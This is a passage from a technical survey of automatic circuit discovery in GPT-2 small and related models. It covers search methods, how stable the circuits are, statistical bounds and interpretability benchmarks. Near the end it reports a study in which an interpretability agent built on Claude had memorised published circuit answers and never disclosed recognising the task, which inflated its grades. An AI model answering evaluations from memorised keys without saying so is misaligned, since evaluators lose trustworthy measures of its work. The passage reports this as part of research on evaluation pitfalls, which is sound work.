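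The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. All the circuits came from automatic searches, so the 73.2 per cent figure measures how far such searches can be trusted on this task, not the accuracy of the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

### The parts of the account that hold up

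The late heads have the best support. Nainani and colleagues found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads when they repeated the search on prompts where the proposed algorithm would fail, and no later test gives a reason to doubt that these heads account for most of the model's choice between the two names. The negative heads also remain part of the circuit and are now better explained.

The induction heads are in the circuit partly because of how Wang and colleagues corrupted the prompts. They used prompts with three unrelated names, which remove the repetition that these heads detect. Head 5.5, one of the four induction heads, ranks second with these prompts. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), all four would fall out of the top 26 with symmetric name replacement, another common corruption. The heads may well do what Wang and colleagues described, but a researcher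 who had started with symmetric name replacement would probably have published a circuit without them.

The three-step algorithm is now best read as a description of how GPT-2 small handles the original prompts. The model usually gets the answer right when both names repeat, which the algorithm cannot explain, and it seems to treat the two name orders differently. The 87 per cent figure was obtained with one particular ablation. A fifth of the listed edges can be removed, but the list lacks edges needed for prompts in which the other name repeats.

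*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* nevertheless calls this circuit the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, because people worked out its head groups and token positions by hand. Researchers often use the circuit to grade automatic search methods. When a method misses the induction heads, the cause may be a poor search or different corrupted prompts.

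## Automatic circuit search on the greater-than task

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by repeatedly patching a component, checking the output, and moving one step back through the model. A program can do this faster than a person and test many more candidates, but testing more candidates also creates more chances to return a circuit that only looks right. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small illustrates both effects, because researchers first found it by hand and later searched for it automatically.

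### The circuit found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. If $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of continuing with $y$, their measure is the probability difference

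$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y ,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. For the corrupted prompts they changed the start year to one ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so patching in its corrupted output produces errors.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to work back from the output and found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11). The heads attend from the final position to the start year and copy it to the final position. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, and layer 11 mainly raises those of the first 50 or so. With everything outside the circuit running on 01 prompts, the probability difference was 0.727, about 89 per cent of the full model's. When only the circuit ran on 01 prompts, the difference fell to −0.366.

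They also tried other circuits of similar size and location, which did very badly unless they kept an unbroken path from the heads through the MLP layers to the output. This result is better evidence for the circuit than the 89 per cent alone. But the seven heads still received their normal input from all earlier layers, so the test doesn't cover how the model processes the start year before it reaches the heads.

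### The size of the search space

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number is this large because the graph treats the query, key and value of each head as separate inputs. A head in layer $l$, counting from zero, can read the token vector and the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP layer) of every earlier layer. An MLP layer can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output can read all 157 sources:

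$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\big[\,36\,(1+13l) + (13+13l)\,\big] + 157 = 32{,}491 .$$

Each edge may be in the circuit or out of it, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Méloux and colleagues estimate that even measuring the edges one by one takes two runs of the model per edge for each prompt, or 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Search methods differ mostly in how they avoid running the model this many times.

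### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the manual procedure in an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the complete graph, at the output node.
2. Take an edge that enters the current node and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
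4. When all the edges into this node are done, go on to the next node, working back towards the input.

If $G$ is the full model and $H$ what remains of the graph, the condition for removing edge $e$ is

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau .$$

ACDC's threshold determines the size of the circuit it finds. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that people had found by hand, and these covered all five of that circuit's component types. This shows that ACDC can reproduce the manual work, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit is right, because ACDC ran the same kind of patching on the same task and would probably miss anything that this method misses.

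ACDC also failed in some settings. Conmy and colleagues tried it on two Tracr programs, whose true circuits are known. It did poorly when it patched in values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered one circuit perfectly, at any threshold, when it used zeros instead. In one case the result depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. This can happen, for example, when either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, because the algorithm removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

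### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. Let $a_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $a'_u$ its output on the corrupted one, $x_v$ the input of $v$, and $L$ the task's measure, here the probability difference. The score is

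$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v} .$$

The first factor is how much the patch would change the value on the edge. The second, the gradient, is how fast the output changes when the receiver's input changes slightly. Their product estimates the effect of the patch without performing it. One forward run on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward run gives the gradients at all the receivers, so three runs are enough to score every edge.

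The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole change, and it can miss an important edge if it doesn't. Suppose that the value on an edge is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the output rises with this value only until it reaches 1:

$$L(a) = \min(a, 1).$$

Patching would change the output from 1 to 0, a real effect of 1. But the curve is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient is 0, the score is $3 \times 0 = 0$, and the search discards the edge.

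Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) in 2024. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. At $a = 0.5$, $1.5$ and $2.5$, the gradient is 1, 0 and 0. The average is $\tfrac13$, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$, which is the true effect. With $m$ points, the gradient calculation takes about $m$ times as much compute.

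Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that EAP-IG can still rank edges wrongly. The usual version moves the token vectors from corrupted to clean in equal steps, but an activation deep in the network may respond unevenly. In their example, two branches, A and B, add up to the output. These are the values for branch A:

| Third of the path | Change in A's activation | Gradient |
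|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Last | 1/3 | 1 |

A's true effect is $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac23$. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, $\tfrac53$, by the average gradient, $\tfrac23$, and gets a score of 1.11. Branch B has a true effect of 1 and a score of 1, so EAP-IG ranks A, the weaker branch, first. The paper's scores are three times as large for both branches, which doesn't alter the ranking. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by the change that occurred in that step. They prove that this gives the right order whenever the branches are just added together. Real networks combine their parts in more complicated ways, and CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than those of EAP-IG.

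### Learned masks and token positions

ACDC decides about one edge at a time, and attribution methods score each edge separately. A learned mask treats them together. Each edge $e$ gets a number $z_e$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted values:

$$\tilde a_e = z_e\, a_e + (1 - z_e)\, a'_e .$$

Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective rewards agreement with the full model and penalises edges that remain on. At the end, the researcher rounds each $z_e$ to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which masks heads and MLP layers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues masked edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

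Masks can in principle account for edges that matter only in combination. But learning a mask is also training, and Ramanujan and colleagues showed that selecting which weights to delete can produce good performance by itself. A mask that scores well on the prompts used to train it needs to be tested on other prompts.

| Method | How it chooses edges | Approximate model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
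| Exact patching | Measures each edge separately | 65,000 |
| ACDC | Removes edges in sequence | Up to 32,000 |
| EAP | Uses the gradient at one point | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | Averages the gradient over $m$ points | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
| Learned masks | Adjusts all the masks together | 1 forward and 1 backward for each training step |

Most of these methods give an edge a single score for the whole prompt. In the greater-than circuit, an edge that helped at the start year (+0.3) and did harm at the final position (−0.3) would score zero in total and drop out. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended EAP to score positions separately. Since prompts vary in length, they divide each one into spans by role, such as "start year", and compare spans instead of token numbers. This makes the set of candidates larger, and how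 the prompt is divided can affect the result. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) includes a position-aware version, but they have so far validated it only for GPT-2 on the indirect object task.

### How much the circuit changes with the data

If a search has found the model's mechanism, another sample of similar prompts should lead to much the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested this for EAP-IG. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one at random, with replacement (a bootstrap), and repeated the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that occur in either circuit:

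$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|} .$$

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

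Some of this variation arises because an edge can matter much more on one prompt than on another. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because the search then applies a cutoff, a small change in an edge's average score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

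The table probably exaggerates the effect of resampling, though. The Llama circuits for the indirect object task gave a different answer from the model on about two thirds of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 15 to 22 per cent in the other two tests. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuits generalise badly to small changes in the data. Yet the circuit they found in Llama 3.2 1B without resampling had an error of 65 per cent, so something else must differ between the tests. Many of the circuits are also tiny. On the task of matching verbs to subjects, GPT-2 small had a perfect Jaccard index of 1.00 because the circuit consisted of one edge.

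The choice of settings mattered at least as much as the data. For greater-than in the Instruct model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10. Their error rates were similar, at 19 and 20 per cent, but the circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied several settings at once and obtained 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches did narrow down the candidate edges a great deal.

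The most frequent edges agree only partly with the circuit found by hand. As expected, the connection from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5 per cent of circuits, and the one from MLP layer 9 to layer 10 in 89.1 per cent. But only two of Hanna and colleagues' seven heads (8.8 and 9.1) occur in the 50 most frequent edges. The third most frequent edge connects head 9.9 to the output, and that head is not one of the seven, although it is a name mover in the indirect object circuit. The evidence for the greater-than account is therefore much stronger for the late MLP layers than for the particular heads that supply the year.

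Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit's average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the circuits in the table meets that threshold. They also suggest varying the settings and the strength of the corruption, and reporting how likely each edge is to appear rather than a single definitive circuit. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe the circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable under resampling. Their software ranks whole components or neurons, not edges, which may account for part of the difference, because two searches can agree on the heads and disagree on the connections between them.

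### Three kinds of variance

Wu and colleagues separate three sources of variation that need different remedies. The first is resampling the prompts. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each set in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and compared the circuits in pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, so some of the instability comes from poor scoring, which better methods can reduce.

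Rephrasing is harder to deal with. For the grammar task in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, they applied the circuit from a prompt with one template to a prompt with another. The full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but the circuit gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

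This seems to contradict the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found between circuits for paraphrases. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between single prompts, and they did not paraphrase the grammar task.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible in practice to find one circuit that covers a task, because there are endless ways to phrase the task. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* omits the "may". The evidence supports only the weaker claim, because endless templates could still share a limited number of circuits, and in this experiment many templates shared just two.

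The third kind of variance, between single examples, is mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues found that the prompts with the worst faithfulness scores tended to be those with little effect in the full model, and that the absolute gap between circuit and model on these prompts was usually small. The extreme scores therefore come mainly from dividing by an effect close to zero, as probably happened in Miller and colleagues' results. To fix this, Wu and colleagues sum the effects over all prompts before dividing. This stops a few prompts from dominating the result, but it also lets errors in opposite directions cancel, as they did in causal scrubbing.

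### Searching and testing on the same data

Even a stable search can make an unremarkable circuit look significant. If none of the 32,491 edges had any effect and a researcher tested each at the usual 5 per cent level, about 1,600 would pass by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each edge would have to pass at about 0.00015 per cent.

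Keeping the highest-scoring circuit also biases the faithfulness estimate upward. If 100 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 70 per cent, and each is measured with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will usually be about 82 per cent. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval around that score will probably miss the true value, because it isn't adjusted for choosing the highest of 100 scores.

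Correcting for a hypothesis that changes during testing is harder still. A researcher whose greater-than circuit fails on some prompts may add an edge, raise the threshold or switch to another measure, and then test again on the same prompts. An ordinary significance test requires the analysis to be fixed beforehand, but here nobody knows how many analyses the researcher would have tried if the results had been different. Registering the plan, as Mahale did, leaves the researcher less freedom to change the analysis. Random circuits like those of Shi and colleagues provide a valid comparison only if they go through the same selection as the circuit under test.

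### Bounds that remain valid while testing continues

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method for researchers who check their results as they go. They first have to state what they are measuring: a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, a distribution of prompts $X$ and a distribution of interventions $I$. The target is the average score over both,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

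For greater-than, $Y$ might be the share of the probability difference that a circuit restores on a random prompt. After $n$ tests, a standard interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed average, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. This holds only if the researcher chose $n$ in advance. Someone who looks after every prompt and stops at a favourable moment has many chances to be misled.

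Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all the possible stopping points. The $n$th look is allotted $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so the total never exceeds $\delta$, however long the testing continues. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent and 2,000 tests, this widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070, but the interval is valid at all stopping points simultaneously.

A second version gives a much smaller margin when scores vary little. It tests each possible value $m$ of the average with a hypothetical gambler, who starts with one dollar and bets against $m$ as the scores come in. If $m$ is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 per cent. The method rules out every value against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. In the experiments on GPT-2, this reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from 0.070 to about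 0.005.

The researcher may also run more tests on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. If one kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated distribution but 40 per cent of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter, so that the average still refers to the stated distribution. The choice of each intervention can depend on all earlier results, but not on its own result.

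A researcher who keeps changing the circuit can't still claim the original guarantee. For a list of $K$ candidates, Asiaee's basic remedy is again to divide $\delta$ by $K$. With 32,491 candidates, the simpler margin after 2,000 tests of each would grow only from 0.070 to 0.086. Allowing for every possible subgraph would raise it to about 2.4, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the researcher can avoid this correction by searching on one set of prompts, fixing the circuit, and computing the bound on prompts not used in the search.

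The guarantee also applies only to the stated tests. A simplified version of a small image classifier, which kept half of the units in one layer, scored 0.99 when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped and 0.69 when the chance was 50 per cent. Both scores can be correct, and we can't tell from them which test is the right one.

A tight bound also does not establish that the circuit is the mechanism. On the indirect object task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their clean outputs in a corrupted run. Certifying a recovery of at least 90 per cent took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for a circuit of three name movers. Restoring late heads such as the name movers brings back the answer without showing how the model found it.

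## Scoring circuit search against networks with known answers

To test whether a search method returns the circuits that models really use, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. At first they used circuits found by hand. Conmy and colleagues counted the parts of the published circuit as correct and everything else as wrong, then measured how many of each ACDC returned. *IBCircuit* (2026) still grades a new search method this way, on the indirect object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small.

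Scoring search methods against published circuits is circular, because those circuits came from the same kind of patching that the methods automate. Later tests found that the circuits included unnecessary edges and missed others. A method that finds a real connection the researchers overlooked therefore scores lower than one that repeats their mistake. *IBCircuit*'s method did better than the older methods on the indirect object task but worse than ACDC on greater-than. *IBCircuit* suggests that greater-than is harder to learn because many different years are correct, but errors in the published circuit could also explain the result.

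### Networks built to contain a circuit

One way out is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it. Tracr does this with programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's components can do. In the program that computes the share of x's so far, one component writes a 1 at every x and a 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to all positions up to the current one, $i$, which averages the marks:

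$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbf{1}[t_j = x].$$

A compiler that turns a program into transformer weights assigns each step of the program to a component, and that assignment is the known circuit. But compiled weights are very different from trained ones. The compiler gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to make the search harder.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise with 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to contain a circuit compiled by Tracr. The training swaps internal values between prompts. When a component that should hold a certain variable is given its value from another prompt, the output must change exactly as the program's output would if that variable were changed. The "strict" version also requires that swapping values outside the circuit leave the output unchanged. Without that condition, the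 networks did not implement the intended circuits correctly. Strict training can still fail, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying it to 30 more candidates and keeping the 8 that passed a check.

On these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than Subnetwork Probing and about as well as EAP-IG. It is less clear how much this tells us about ordinary models. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art ones. That is plausible, but ACDC's earlier failure on a Tracr program disappeared when zeros replaced the resampled values, so a failure may only mean that the ablation didn't suit the artificial network. Success tells us even less about ordinary models, because each test network is tiny and contains a single circuit, whereas the heads of GPT-2 serve many tasks at once and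 sometimes compensate for one another. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, there is no known established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) mostly scores circuit search without a known answer. Its circuit track runs search methods on ordinary models and measures how well the circuits they find reproduce the model's output. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. MIB uses only model-task pairs in which the model is right at least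 75 per cent of the time, and the final scores come from prompts that the entrants never see.

A search method ranks the model's edges, and MIB builds a series of circuits from the top 0.1 per cent up to the top 50 per cent. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

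Two measures summarise the series. With $C_k$ as the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, and the best CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0. Circuits that match the model exactly at every size have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. Circuits with a faithfulness of 2 at every size have a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1. CPR therefore rewards circuits for doing better than the model, although in the indirect object circuit, doing better than the model was a sign that something was missing.

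Both measures also give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits containing 20 to 100 per cent of the edges account for 80 per cent of the area, while those containing less than 1 per cent account for less than 1 per cent. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, note that even a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

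In the 2025 shared task, three teams entered eight methods. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants and a learned mask | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG scores, without edges whose sign changes between resamples | 1.89 | 0.02 |

The combined method had the highest CPR on this task. The method that filters out unstable edges did especially well on CMD, though the methods' CMD scores hardly differ here. It did badly on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

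Arad and colleagues also list baseline scores on InterpBench, which measure how well a ranking separates the true edges from the rest. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, EAP-IG scored 0.71, and a random ranking scored 0.44. On the ordinary models, EAP-IG had the better CMD in ten of eleven combinations. So the method that better reproduced a model's output was slightly worse at finding the true edges.

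By September 2026, Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr is a learned mask. Each training step picks a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring edges, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference, which is very nearly what CPR measures. Since an exact copy of the model would score 1, an average of 5.6 means that the circuits far overshoot the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues call unbounded overshoot a flaw of CPR and add their own measure, based on how often circuits of each size rank the right answer higher, with more weight on small circuits.

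Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that a single untuned run of their method, JuntaLearner, beats MAttr's published circuits on CMD. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of heads and can hold randomly chosen later heads at their original values so they can't compensate. In the indirect object circuit, ordinary patching gives the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the main name movers only 0.14. Holding later heads fixed changes these figures to 0.60 and 1.16, which fits what the heads do in the intact model. JuntaLearner also did better on two measures the paper introduces: how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and how much of that damage is specific to the task.

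*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports results for a third method, but only on Llama 3.1. Compared with the methods in the original benchmark, it reports the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two. The leading method on MIB therefore depends on whether one wants circuits that do the task well or circuits that behave like the model.

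### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Benchmarks of this kind assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing pairs of equally sized circuits. They measured faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's outputs and the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured $Q$, the share on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. For the greater-than task, $Q$ is the share of valid years. A pair is misranked if the more faithful circuit has the lower $Q$.

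They used ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks (indirect objects, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms). The InterpBench circuits are known but still needed some interpretation. In one network, the listed graph has 30 edges, but reproducing what its components do took 587 edges.

Geng and colleagues first ran the experiment without search methods. They took each published or known circuit and swapped some of its edges (or heads, for acronyms) for an equal number from outside it. They replaced as little as a single part and as much as 75 per cent of the circuit. The table shows the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order, for each kind of ablation used to measure faithfulness.

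| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the greater-than task, a faithfulness score based on zeros was no better for choosing between circuits than a coin toss, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

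Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method returned. On the four language-model tasks, with resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2 per cent of pairs from a learned edge mask, 15.9 per cent from EAP, 20.6 per cent from ACDC and 24.4 per cent from EAP-IG. Misranking persisted when they switched from KL divergence to logit or probability differences.

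Their explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A name mover head reads the whole residual stream, so if most of that sum comes from another prompt, the head may attend elsewhere and write output it would never write in the intact model. A circuit can then get a high score because it still works on these altered inputs.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's values on connections outside the circuits. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80 per cent of the eligible groups of connections down to 5 per cent. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection made faithfulness favour the circuit with the higher $Q$ on both the original and the held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups was enough.

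### The yardstick is also an intervention

To compute $Q$, Geng and colleagues also ablate everything outside the circuit, always by resampling, so $Q$ doesn't measure how the circuit works inside the intact model. When faithfulness uses resampling too, both measurements give the circuit the same kind of foreign input, so altered inputs alone can't explain why the two disagree. The measurements also differ in their prompts and in what they measure. KL divergence compares all the probabilities, whereas $Q$ counts only the final answers, which a small shift in probability can change when two options are nearly tied.

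Many of the disagreements are small. Among search outputs on the language-model tasks, with resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points. Each of the 100 prompts was run with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt that is a difference of two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more. The range of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent is a good reason not to choose between circuits on small differences in faithfulness, but weak evidence that search methods regularly discard much better circuits.

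The jump from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent on greater-than shows that zeros and resampling rank the circuits differently, but it can't show which ranking is better, because $Q$ favours resampling by construction. In one network with a known circuit, zero ablation gave a better score than the true circuit's to all 30 circuits with three quarters of the true edges replaced. Those 30 matched the model's answers only 11 per cent of the time on average, while the true circuit matched them 99.9 per cent of the time. With resampling, across all ten networks, faithfulness misranked only 50 of 1,769 comparisons between the true circuit and an edited one, and none of those errors lost as much as five points. These results are strong evidence against zeros in these networks, but weaker evidence for resampling in general, because the networks learned their circuits through swaps between prompts, which is what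 resampling does.

A high $Q$ doesn't show that a circuit is the true mechanism either, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In one InterpBench network, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model on every test prompt, while the true circuit of the same size agreed on 97.8 per cent. In another, circuits with three quarters of their true edges replaced still agreed on 90 per cent. The published docstring circuit agreed on only 34 per cent.

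The restoration experiment lacks a control. Restoring the intact model's values moves both circuits' outputs towards the model's, and with up to 50 attempts per pair, some selection of values might reverse the ranking whatever caused it. Confirming the reversal on new prompts shows that it is stable, but not that restoration favours the better circuit. One could run the same search on 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If it reversed nearly all of those too, the experiment would show only that the rankings are fragile.

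### Agents that have read the answer key

Researchers also use published circuits to grade AI systems that explain what a circuit's components do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent received a circuit's components and 20 prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, chose patching experiments to run or attention patterns to examine, and revised its hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then sorted the components into groups, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched those in six published analyses.

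The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the grades, one of which is that some of the published labels are doubtful. An agent would lose marks for disputing that one head in Pythia-160M is a "previous-token head", even though on 150 ordinary texts that head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

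Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the indirect object circuit, it listed the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and other groups by layer and head number without running any experiments. Its list of duplicate-token heads included two that Wang and colleagues hadn't placed in that group. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, its explanations mostly avoided the paper's terms, and its score was imperfect, so a researcher would have seen no sign of memorisation in the results. For other tasks it could guess a plausible algorithm from the task alone.

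To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect object task changed little until the shuffled results made up about 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall means memory alone doesn't explain the performance. The steady accuracy before that could reflect either memory or a pattern that was still visible through the noise.

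One proposed score can be computed without a published explanation of the circuit. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Swapping the QK matrices and the OV matrices in turn gives a distance between any two heads, and a good grouping puts heads with small distances together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the indirect object circuit scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score checks only the grouping, so an agent could score well and still describe every group wrongly. Two heads in different layers might also do the same job but read their inputs from different directions, in which case swapping them would change the output. Newly trained networks with known circuits would be a more direct test, because no descriptions of those circuits could have been in any model's training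 data.

### A learned search policy and its three checks

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) automates the search for edges instead of the explanation. It uses a small network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. The network starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG scores highest and removes edges in batches, and it is rewarded for small circuits that stay faithful. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours, such as choosing a pronoun or completing a syllogism.

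High faithfulness was the training objective, so Khadka added three checks:

- Ground-truth recovery: the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named for six of the behaviours.
- Necessity: removing the circuit from the model brought faithfulness down to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- Specificity: random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero.

These tests are easier to pass than they sound. The "ground truth" is again a set of published circuits. The circuits being tested have 480 to 1,175 edges, in a model with only 156 heads and MLP layers, so they could include most of the named components by accident. Choosing 500 edges at random from about 32,000 will nearly always break the path from input to output. Removing hundreds of important edges will damage almost any behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measure is stricter, because it subtracts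 the harm that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

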